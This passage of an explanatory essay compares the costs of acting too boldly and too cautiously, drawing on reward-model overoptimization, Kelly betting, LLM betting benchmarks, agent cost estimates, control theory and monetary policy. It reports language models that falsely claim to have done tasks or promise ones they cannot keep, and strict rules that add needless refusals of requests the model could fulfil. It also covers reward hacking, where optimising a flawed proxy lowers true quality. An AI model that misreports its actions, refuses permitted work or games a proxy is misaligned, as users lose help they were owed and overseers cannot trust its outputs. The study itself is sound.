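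Ordinary noise in the proxy wouldn't produce the fall. If true scores were normally distributed and the proxy added independent normal noise, the average true score would keep rising as the proxy score rose, though more slowly. The proxy's errors must therefore be worse than ordinary noise among the highest-scoring answers, as in the example with the worthless 5%.

The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true scores.

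### Is the far side of the peak steeper?

The best-of-n formula gives the same parabola as in betting. The curve falls as fast as it rises, so moving twice the best distance loses the whole gain.

But a developer controls $d$ only indirectly, by choosing n, and $d$ grows very slowly with n. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that $d^2$ grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the length of training. Training for $c$ times the best length therefore leaves $c(1-\ln c)$ of the best gain. The next table shows how much of the best gain each error loses if the best n is 100.

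| Size of error | Too many answers | Too few answers | Training too long | Training too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 39% | 15% |
| Factor of 4 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 255% | 40% |

A loss above 100% means the system ends up worse than if nobody had optimised it. The formula may not hold that far past the peak, and it fails very close to the start.

In best-of-n, choosing from too few answers loses slightly more of the gain than choosing from too many, even when errors are compared as ratios. A developer would have to sample about five million answers to lose the whole gain. In reinforcement learning, training for twice the best time loses about two and a half times as much of the gain as training for half the best time. But when the errors are equal in length, training too little loses more. Training 50% less than the best time loses 15% of the gain and training 50%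 more loses 11%, so the gain falls more slowly after the best time than it rises before it.

These results are average scores from one judge. If one answer in a thousand did serious harm that the large reward model didn't detect, the curve wouldn't show it. In the example with the worthless answers, the curve falls more steeply past its peak because the errors are concentrated among the top-scored answers, and those answers are worth nothing.

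*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, for best-of-n and several similar methods, average true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem allows either side of a peak to be steeper.

### Selecting less greedily

If quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it with HedgeTune, a procedure from the same paper. HedgeTune finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can tune n, or it can tune λ in *soft* best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, giving an answer with score $r$ a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the score has no influence, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n.

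In one test the researchers collected 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for its top 5%. Once n reached about 50, a well-chosen $\lambda$ raised average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n. The researchers also trained small reward models on comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these models improved true reward up to a point, and tuning $\lambda$ kept the system near that peak. Others were misleading from the start, so the best policy was to ignore them. The developer needs some true scores to tell these cases apart, even though a proxy is meant to reduce the need for them.

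Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out a guarantee that uses only the size of the reward model's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be its typical error on the language model's ordinary answers, and let $C$ measure how rare good answers are among them. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

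once n is large enough. The first term is the risk that none of the n answers is good, and the second is the risk that the program picks an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the loss really does grow with $\sqrt{n}$, so the second term isn't an artefact of the proof.

As with the measured best-of-n curve, halving n from its best value is worse than doubling it. Halving n raises this bound by 14%, and doubling it raises the bound by 11%. But only overcommitment has no natural limit, because a developer with more computing power can always raise n.

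Their alternative separates caution from computing power. The program makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly. This limits how much more likely any answer can become, much as a quantilizer does. Sampling more answers brings the program closer to its intended distribution without making it greedier. The part of its regret bound that depends on $\beta$ is

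$$\beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The two terms are equal at the best $\beta$, so being too cautious by a factor of two raises the bound by the same amount as being too bold by a factor of two. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the pessimistic method didn't fall. The problems have right answers, so this result doesn't depend on a second reward model to score the answers.

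The right amount of optimisation also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the divergence from the original model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data set by only 37%.

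They tested this with three sizes of reward model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They advise letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A developer who thinks she has ten times as much data as she does then sets $K$ only about 2.3 too high.

In their theory, raising $K$ beyond what the data support doesn't help, but it does no harm. This is because they assume a proxy that equals the average true reward given the data, which is how a Bayesian with the right prior would score answers. The fall past the peak comes from reward models that don't have this property.

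### A coin with known odds

People can overcommit even when their estimates are right. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it came up heads 60% of the time. Players had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 flips, and could stake any part of their money on either side. They would keep their winnings up to a limit, which turned out to be $250.

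The Kelly stake is 20% on heads. In simulations, anyone who always staked between 10% and 20% had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust, which meant finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91. Eighteen people staked everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once.

The average stake was a cautious-looking 15% of the player's money, but individual players switched between very small and very large bets. Losses grow faster than stakes, so a player can overcommit even with a moderate average stake. A gambler who stakes 60% on every fourth flip and nothing on the others also averages 15%, but loses about 2% per flip in the long run, while staking 15% every time would earn about 2%.

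The simulations also compared staking too little with staking too much. The chance of reaching the limit is about 70% with a stake of either 5%, a quarter of Kelly, or 40%, double Kelly, but those who miss the limit do worse with the larger stake. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of all those staking 40% would end with less than $2, while almost nobody staking 5% would end with less than the original $25.

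Samuelson's objection to Kelly doesn't justify staking everything, as some players did. Because of the limit, a moderate constant stake gave an expected payout of nearly $240, so even someone who cared only about the average payout had no reason to stake everything. Players didn't know the limit in advance, though, and some may have hoped for more.

The experiment shows that better estimates wouldn't have been enough for these players. They chose their own stakes and changed them as they went, so the experiment isn't a controlled comparison of overbetting with underbetting. The comparison between 5% and 40% comes from simulation.

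### A season of football bets

Language models have faced a harder version of the problem, in which they also had to estimate the probabilities. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each model had historical results, player statistics and the bookmakers' odds. It could write and run code to build forecasts, then bet on home wins, draws, away wins and the number of goals. Its instructions were to maximise the long-run growth of its money.

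Each model played the season five times. The last column compares each model's forecasts with the market's on the bets that model placed, using log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A positive figure means the model's forecasts were worse.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
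| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. Grady and colleagues mainly blame forecasts that were worse than the market's, and say that poor staking often made the losses larger. The odds also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. A gambler with no skill who stakes 6% of his money on each of 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed, should expect to lose about 29% to that margin alone.

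The rules required at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays but allowed bets of a penny. A model that staked a penny each matchday would have risked £1.20 in all, or about 0.5% of the actual starting bankroll of £220. Even if it had lost every bet, it would have beaten every model's average return, though it would also have missed the profits made in the three profitable runs.

One GPT-5.4 run came close to this policy. Its forecasts had a log loss of 0.974 against the market's 0.971, so it concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. Most runs kept betting. In nine of the 25 runs, the model had no principled rule for sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never used it. One Kimi run had a correct quarter-Kelly function, but because of a garbled command it staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

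Using fractional Kelly didn't solve the problem either. In the season's first match, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley a 40.1% chance, while the odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. Full Kelly on that estimate is 32% of the bankroll. The model used quarter Kelly and staked £17, or 8% of the bankroll, along with two smaller bets on the same match, and lost all three. If the market was right, the best stake on Burnley was zero. The quarter Kelly stake was the same as a full Kelly stake on a 19% estimate, which is still far above the market's 12.5%.

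In the same run, the model then rebuilt its forecasts to lean towards the bookmakers' odds, as Benter did in Hong Kong, and its money recovered from a low of £135 to £219 by the end of the season. Runs in which the model kept updating both its forecasts and its methods lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs in which it never adapted. Stronger models adapted more, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting.

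The best human result came from someone with two years' experience building football models and a week to prepare. This person tested about 260 features, kept fewer than ten, and made 5.1% from only 39 bets. Many of the AI models also tested strategies on old data and found apparent profits that later vanished, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

KellyBench shows how much agents can lose by betting on an edge they don't have. It is weaker evidence about undercommitment, because an agent with no edge can hardly bet too little. The human bettor would have missed a 5.1% gain by staying out, while the AI models' average losses from betting ranged from 7.9% to 89.6%, but these were different bettors with different forecasts. The benchmark also covers a single season, in which one late result could rescue a run. GPT-5.4's best run depended on a winning bet at odds of 10. The models tested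 were from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

In a test at the 2026 World Cup, four language models each placed a fixed virtual bet of $100 on each of the 104 matches. The matches took place after the models' training, so they couldn't have remembered the results. None of them forecast better than the betting market overall. Their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%, and betting on the market's favourite in every match earned more than any of them. Because the stakes were fixed, the models could overcommit only by betting against the market, and all four lost money on those bets. One tournament is too short to rank the models reliably.

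### Underestimating the work left to do

An agent also has to estimate how much more time or money a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They recorded each attempt, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model had to give a range for how much more the task would take or declare it impossible.

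In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognised failure in the last fifth of the attempt, when stopping would save little of the budget.

Lin and colleagues then calculated that stopping the first time an agent declared a task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) used on failed attempts. It would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the agent would sometimes abandon a task it could have finished.

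Whether an agent should stop early depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of equal cost and would fail at 40. If stopping early halves the cost of those failures but loses three successes, it saves the cost of 20 attempts. Stopping early is therefore better if a success is worth less than the cost of about seven attempts. A software repair worth a hundred times its computing cost is well above that threshold, so stopping early would lose more than it saves.

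The optimism is well established for these tasks, but the savings are hypothetical because the models made their estimates during replays, which had no effect on what they did. An agent that knew it could stop might also plan differently from the start.

### Promises that nothing can keep

A language model can be wrong about its own abilities too. If someone asks a chatbot for a reminder tomorrow, it may agree even though it won't run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent 293 such requests to language models with different tools. They counted a reply as a failure if the model promised something impossible, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something possible but didn't call the tool for it.

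With no tools and no information about their situation, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies. The judge tended to label too many replies as failures, but after correcting for this, Tang and colleagues still put the small models' rate at 31.5% or higher. About half the requests were templates the researchers wrote, and the models failed more often on those than on the rest, which came from existing collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support requests.

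The researchers tried three remedies on the small models: telling the model what it could and couldn't do after the conversation, giving it strict rules about promises, and checking each reply and having the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Needless refusals are measured as a share of the requests the model could have fulfilled.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
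|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give strict rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the model can't fulfil any of these requests, so extra caution causes no needless refusals. With a scheduler, it could fulfil about two thirds of them. Per 100 requests, the strict rules then prevent about four failures and add about six needless refusals. The rules are worthwhile only if a failure is at least a third worse than a needless refusal. Checking and rewriting replies prevents about twelve failures and adds less than one refusal, because it changes only those that seem to have gone wrong.

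The experiment counts both kinds of error but doesn't measure the harm they do. A user who hears that the chatbot can't help may set a phone alarm, while one who believes its promise may forget to pay the rent.

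## When does too little commitment cost more than too much?

The case for caution depends on several assumptions, and when one of them fails, undercommitting can do more harm than overcommitting. One assumption is that the user has another way to get the task done. A chatbot that wrongly refuses to set a reminder does little harm if the user has a phone alarm, but without one, the refusal can do as much harm as a broken promise.

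### When keeping the money is no use

A gambler has £50 and owes £100 tonight to the mafia, who will kill him if he doesn't pay. Shepp (2009) uses this story to introduce a problem from a classic book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. Suppose the only game available pays even money and he wins it 45% of the time. The Kelly stake is zero because he loses 10p on average for every pound he stakes, but he will be killed if he keeps his £50.

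Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, works through the mathematics. A gambler who starts with $x$ pounds and always stakes £1 reaches a target of $a$ pounds before going broke with probability

$$\frac{(q/p)^x - 1}{(q/p)^a - 1}$$

where $p$ is his chance of winning each bet and $q = 1-p$. With £50, a target of £100 and a 45% chance, this comes to about one in 23,000. The same formula covers larger fixed stakes if the stake becomes the unit of money. The last column shows what happens if the game favours him instead.

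| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching £100 if he wins 45% of bets | Chance if he wins 55% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| £5 | 12% | 88% |
| £10 | 27% | 73% |
| £25 | 40% | 60% |
| £50 | 45% | 55% |

Small stakes fail in the unfair game because the gambler bets more money in total. The gambler finishes with either £100 or nothing, so his chance of success is his average final wealth divided by £100. One bet of £50 costs him £5 on average, which leaves £45 and a 45% chance. If he bets £1 at a time, he places about 500 bets on average and loses almost all £50.

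Dubins and Savage proved that in an unfair game no strategy beats *bold play*, which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Other strategies can equal it. With £60, for example, the gambler has a 53% chance of reaching £100 whether he first stakes £40, as in bold play, or £10, provided that he stakes everything if he falls to £50.

The last column shows that a terrible fallback doesn't justify betting big on its own. If the odds are in the gambler's favour, small stakes make him almost certain to survive, but only if he has time for hundreds of bets. With time for only one or two, his best chance is 55%, which he gets by staking everything. With time for three, he can raise it to 57% by opening with £25.

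Other emergencies work the same way. If a patient will certainly die without treatment, trying an experimental drug causes no regret even if the doctor overrates it, as long as the drug can't make things worse and no better treatment exists. Similarly, suppose the robust planner who had to choose between a sure 3 and a gamble on winning or losing 10 instead faced a sure loss of 10. The gamble could never do worse, so the planner would take it however little it trusted its estimate.

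Time pressure doesn't always favour boldness, though. Zhang (2009) describes a version in which the gambler's debt grows each time he places a bet. Chen, Shepp and Zame found that bold play is no longer always best in this version, even though the growing debt seems to give him even more reason to finish quickly.

The gambler also has to be right about his fallback. If the mafia's threat is a bluff, staking £50 costs him £5 on average for nothing. An agent that wrongly believes it is in an emergency will overcommit even if it estimates the odds perfectly.

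### When trying an option teaches the agent about it

Unlike an offline learner, an agent that sees the results of its choices soon discovers that an overrated option is bad, but it may never try an underrated option and so never learn that it is good.

The pessimist in Ni and colleagues' example knows one of two options and never tries the other. If the known option succeeds half the time and the other 70% of the time, the pessimist loses an average of 0.2 successes per choice. Its regret reaches 2,000 after 10,000 choices and grows with every further choice.

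A greedy learner can also get stuck on the worse option. If it tries the second option, which is better, and stays with it only as long as the average result is at least 50%, early bad luck will make it abandon that option forever with probability 3/7, or about 43%.

The *upper-confidence rule* avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty where the pessimist makes a deduction. In a standard version, the learner's choice at time $t$ is the option with the highest value of

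$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average result of option $i$ so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries the option and creeps upwards while the learner ignores it. No option therefore stays out of favour forever because of a few bad results.

Write $b_i$ for the bonus, $j$ for the option the learner picks and an asterisk for the best option. If no error is larger than its bonus, which is very likely, then

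$$\mu_j + 2b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j + b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_* + b_* \;\ge\; \mu_*$$

Each choice therefore loses at most twice the bonus of the option the learner picked. Picking a bad option again shrinks its bonus, so the learner can't keep making the same mistake. Over $T$ choices, it picks an option that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, losing at most about $8\ln T/\Delta$ in total.

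The pessimist's limit depends instead on the deduction for the *best* option, which never shrinks if the pessimist never tries that option.

The next table compares the optimist's mistake of trying the second option when it succeeds only 30% of the time with the pessimist's mistake of avoiding it when it succeeds 70% of the time.

| Number of choices | Most the optimist should lose by trying a bad option | What the pessimist loses by avoiding a good one |
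|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 10,000 | about 370 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 550 | 200,000 |

The guarantee is worthless at 1,000 choices, because no agent could lose more than 200 anyway. Over a million choices, undercommitting can lose more than 300 times as much as overcommitting. Xiao and colleagues found that optimism can occasionally win even without feedback, when the records contain few tries of the best options, but the case for optimism is far stronger with feedback.

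But the learner has to survive its experiments. With 10,000 choices, an optimist typically tries the bad option about 460 times before giving up on it. If each try had a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the learner, it would be destroyed more than a third of the time. The learner also needs a model that can account for what it sees. The baker who believed in a single price for bread kept trying large loads without learning that they caused the low price.

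### When the estimates are nearly right

Caution can also be a waste when the agent's errors are small. Engineers often test ideas about this on *linear-quadratic control*, in which a controller keeps pushing a system back towards a target. In the simplest version, the next deviation from the target is

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t - k x_t + \text{noise}$$

where $a$ describes how the system drifts if left alone, and $k$ is how strongly the controller pushes back. The controller pays for the square of each deviation and the square of each push. Here $k$ is the level of commitment, and the best choice of it depends on $a$, which the engineer has to estimate.

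The simplest approach, *certainty equivalence*, is to choose the $k$ that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that once the estimation error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the resulting cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. For an earlier robust controller, *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean et al., 2017) could guarantee only a constant times $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, 100 times as much data cuts the certainty-equivalent bound by a factor of 100 and the robust one by a factor of 10.

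A formula that Mania and colleagues use in their proof shows where the square comes from. In the simple version above, the extra cost of using $k$ instead of the best value $k^*$ is proportional to

$$\frac{(k-k^*)^2}{1-(a-k)^2}$$

The numerator reflects the flat peak that Aldous and Bruss called the error-squared principle. The denominator approaches zero as $a-k$ approaches 1, because deviations then barely shrink between steps. Beyond that point, the system is unstable and the cost grows without limit. The errors therefore have to be small, and Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs much smaller errors than the robust controller to guarantee stability.

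*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $a = 1.05$, where each deviation grows by 5% per step if the controller does nothing and pushing is heavily penalized. The best response is $k^* = 0.106$. The table gives the penalty for other responses.

| Strength of response, as a multiple of the best | Cost, as a multiple of the lowest possible |
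|---|---|
| 0.25 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2.65 |

Halving the response adds about twelve times as much cost as doubling it. This is the reverse of Kelly betting, where a gambler who stakes nothing keeps his money. A controller that does nothing lets the system run away, so the cost of undercommitting has no upper limit. Overcommitting can also destabilise this system, but only at about 19 times the best response.

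Errors in the estimate have equally lopsided effects. If the engineer puts $a$ at 1.01, the controller responds at 40% of the right strength and the system becomes unstable. If she puts it at 1.09, she overshoots by the same amount and the cost rises by only 21%. When Fujinami and colleagues allow $a$ to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8, they can keep the system stable by designing for the largest value, the worst case, which requires a stronger response.

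Dean and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable three-part system 100 times, each time estimating its dynamics from 60 short runs. The certainty-equivalent controller often beat the robust ones when it worked, but it kept the system stable in only about 80 of the 100 cases. In the rest it failed without warning, whereas the robust method reports failure if the uncertainty is too large for it to find a safe controller.

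Fujinami and colleagues later narrowed the theoretical gap by proving that a robust controller can also improve in proportion to the amount of data, though their upper bound on its extra cost can be larger than the one for certainty equivalence by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. They also studied *domain randomization*, which chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over a range of plausible models. In 500 simulations of the same three-part system, both methods needed less data than certainty equivalence to stabilize the system. With more data, domain randomization came to match certainty equivalence, while robust control still performed worse.

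A controller that keeps learning while it runs also has to decide how much to experiment. If it adds random pushes with variance $v$ for $T$ steps, the pushes add about $vT$ to its regret, and the errors in its estimates shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{vT}$. Under the square law, those errors add about $1/v$ in total, so the best choice of $v$ gives a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. Under the weaker guarantee for the original robust controller, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret is 1,000 under the square law and 10,000 under the weaker guarantee. Mania and colleagues note that an optimistic controller also achieves about $\sqrt{T}$, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it.

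All of these results assume that the true system is linear, so that more data shrinks the error. Fujinami and colleagues leave misspecified models for future work. If the model has the wrong form, the error may never become small enough for the square law to apply.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Central banks face a similar control problem when they use interest rates to bring inflation back to target. In 1967 the economist William Brainard gave a reason for them to hold back. Suppose inflation is $d$ points above target, and raising the interest rate by $u$ points lowers it by $\beta u$. The bank doesn't know $\beta$, but it has an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$. If it wants to minimise the average squared miss, its expected loss is

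$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d-\beta u)^2\big] = (d-bu)^2 + s^2u^2$$

The first term is how far the bank expects to miss by, squared. The second is the variance that its own action adds. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$u = \frac{d}{b}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(s/b)^2}$$

A bank that was sure of its estimate would choose $d/b$, so the remaining factor measures its caution. This factor is the same as the best Kelly multiplier for a gambler with a noisy estimate of his edge. Suppose inflation is two points too high and each point on the interest rate lowers it by an estimated 0.5 points. A bank sure of that estimate would raise rates by 4 points. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the bank should raise them by 3.2 points.

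A speech from the Federal Reserve (2024) describes Brainard's approach as finding the best policy for a world without uncertainty and then adjusting it. According to the Banque de France, Jerome Powell, as Federal Reserve chair, compared the idea to starting with a smaller dose when a medicine's potency is unknown. The adjustment needn't be large. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) finds that even a central bank with considerable uncertainty about its policy's effects should respond strongly to shocks.

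Brainard's rule applies only to uncertainty about the action's effect. If the bank is unsure about $d$ instead, the uncertainty adds a constant to its expected loss, which doesn't change the best $u$. As *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* explains, the bank can then act as though its best guess were certain. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established this principle in the 1950s.

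Uncertainty about how long inflation lasts can reverse Brainard's advice. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this result to a 1979 paper by Roger Craine. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose the bank knows the effect of its action and removes $u$ points of a shock of size $d$. After that it does nothing, and a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining inflation carries over from each period to the next. If moving interest rates also has a cost of $u^2$, the total loss is

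$$\frac{(d-u)^2}{1-\rho^2} + u^2$$

If the bank knows that $\rho$ is 0.7, it should remove 66% of the shock. If it thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, it should remove 77%, even though the average is still 0.7, because inflation does much more damage when it lasts longer. A bank that planned for the worst case would assume 0.9 and remove 84%.

Uncertainty here multiplies the inflation that the bank leaves behind, so the bank reduces its risk by doing more. In Brainard's problem it reduces its risk by doing less, because uncertainty multiplies the size of the action. The bank here also loses more by doing too little than by doing too much. If $\rho$ is really 0.9 and the bank assumes 0.5, its regret is 2.7 times as large as if $\rho$ is really 0.5 and it assumes 0.9.

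Researchers have found this effect in more detailed models of the economy. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, shows that uncertainty about how long inflation persists may justify a stronger response, while uncertainty about other parameters weakens the response. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, use a model of the euro area to argue for insuring against inflation that lasts longer than expected.

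Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, reached a similar conclusion by planning for the worst case. In his model, people's expectations of the future affect the economy now, and the central bank doesn't know exactly how strongly spending responds to interest rates or how quickly prices adjust. The rule that performs best in the worst case generally moves interest rates more in response to inflation and output than the rule that would be best if the bank knew both. Shocks have large effects in the worst cases, so the bank has to respond enough to contain them.

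This reversal doesn't always hold. *Monetary policy rules* looks for rules that work well across a large set of economic models, and concludes that uncertainty about which model is right calls for more restraint. A designer who knows only that an agent's model is uncertain therefore can't tell which way to adjust the agent. She also has to know whether the unknown quantity makes action or inaction riskier.

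### When the feared losses exist only in the model

A flawed model can exaggerate danger as well as opportunity. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, consider a bet that nearly always wins £1 per pound staked but has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of losing $x_0$ pounds per pound staked. If the bet is favourable on average, the Kelly stake is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon(1+x_0)}{x_0}$$

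which is always less than $1/x_0$. If the rare loss is 100 times the stake, a Kelly gambler never risks more than 1% of his wealth, even if that loss happens once in a million bets. With a larger stake, a single such loss would leave him with less than nothing, and the logarithm counts that as infinitely bad.

A normal distribution allows losses of any size, so the Kelly stake on a bet with normally distributed returns is exactly zero. This is true even when the average return is four standard deviations above zero and a loss is extremely unlikely. Hsieh and colleagues compared this with the stakes a gambler would choose by looking only at a million simulated results. He would stake about 90% of his wealth if the average return were four standard deviations above zero, and about 20% if it were one.

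Those stakes depend on how much data he looks at. The worst of a million draws from a normal distribution is typically almost five standard deviations below the average, while the worst of a billion is about six below. So a gambler who looked at a longer record would find a worse loss and stake less, even though the bet was the same.

The tiny stake is a mistake only if the extreme losses can't happen. Hsieh and colleagues treat the distribution as true. In that case, a zero stake is correct for someone with logarithmic utility, and the gambler who relies on his data is overcommitting because he hasn't yet seen the extreme loss. If each bet has a one in 10,000 chance of the 100-fold loss, he has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing it in 50 bets. But an investor who buys shares with her own money can't lose more than she paid. If her model uses a normal distribution, it includes losses larger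 than that, and the zero stake results from those impossible losses.

Ignoring the model in favour of the data is risky too. Hsieh and colleagues also calculated the Kelly stake from 110,000 price changes in Apple shares during a single day in 2015. They got about 82% of wealth, whereas assuming normally distributed returns would give zero. But the average price change was only about 1/26 of its standard error, so the data provided little evidence of whether the shares had an edge. If the true edge were as small as that average, the earlier formula would cut the stake to about 0.15% of full Kelly.

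Exaggerated risks lead to undercommitment in other settings too. The baker turned down a good weekend because she planned for rain on Saturday and sunshine on Sunday, a combination that her own models ruled out. Similarly, Carey found that maximising a proxy can give a better guarantee than quantilizing when the proxy can overrate actions by only a limited amount.

### Conditions that make overcommitment the costlier error

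These reversals suggest when a designer should expect overcommitment to do more harm than undercommitment. The case for caution is strongest when most of these conditions hold:

- The fallback is tolerable, and it will still be available later.
- The agent can't recover from a failed attempt, or wouldn't learn the right lesson from it.
- The agent's errors may be too large for the flat top of the curve to absorb.
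- Uncertainty makes action riskier than inaction.
- The severe losses in the agent's model can really happen, and they matter more than the gains it would give up to avoid them.

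## How much caution should be built into an agent?

A designer who decides that overcommitting is the worse error must still choose how cautious to make the agent. In the four settings, this means setting the fraction of the Kelly stake, the penalty for uncertainty, the radius of the uncertainty set, or the quantilizer's $q$. The right value depends on how wrong the agent's estimates are, which is hard to judge from a flawed model.

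### Four dials compared

| Dial | What the designer has to know | How people set it | Twice as bold as is best | Half as bold as is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly multiplier | How large the errors in the estimated edge are compared with the edge | By custom, often at one half, or from a record of similar bets | Loses all the growth | Loses a quarter of the growth |
| Pessimism penalty | How far off each estimate could be | From a confidence level, or by trial and error | The limit on regret may become useless | The limit on regret rises by half |
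| Radius of the uncertainty set | How far the true model could be from the estimated one | From a confidence level, often 95% | Regret of 1 in the gamble below | Regret of 1 in the gamble below |
| Quantilizer's $q$ | How much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does | No settled method | Guarantee falls by 0.31 | Guarantee falls by 0.19 |

The last two columns use a different measure in each row, so they show which mistake is worse for each dial but not which dial is most sensitive. The Kelly row assumes unbiased errors and small stakes, and the quantilizer row uses the exponential example.

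The row for the radius comes from a choice between a sure 3 and a gamble that wins or loses 10, with an estimated 80% chance of winning. If the true chance is 60%, a planner with a radius of 0.2 correctly takes the sure 3, while one with half that radius gambles and gets 1 less on average. If the true chance is 70%, a planner with a radius of 0.1 correctly gambles, while one with double that radius takes the sure 3 and also gets 1 less on average, so the two mistakes are equally bad in this case.

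The effects of setting the pessimism penalty too high or too low are much less symmetric. Suppose the deduction for each option exactly matches the largest error its estimate could have. The learner's choice is then worse than a good option by at most twice the good option's deduction. If the designer doubles every deduction, that limit rises to three times the good option's original deduction. If she halves them, the limit is one and a half times the good option's original deduction plus half the original deduction for the option the learner picks, which may be very large. In the earlier example with one familiar option and 99 barely tried ones, the limit is 0.09 with the right deductions, 0.13 with doubled ones and 2.2 with halved ones. The last limit is useless because no choice in that example can lose more than 1. The learner still picks the same option in all three cases, so halving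 the deductions removes the guarantee without making the choice worse.

Buckman and colleagues prove a similar bound for whole policies, with a number $\alpha$ that scales the deduction from nothing to its full size:

$$\text{regret} \le \inf_\pi\Big(\text{shortfall}(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,u_\pi\Big) + (1-\alpha)\sup_\pi u_\pi$$

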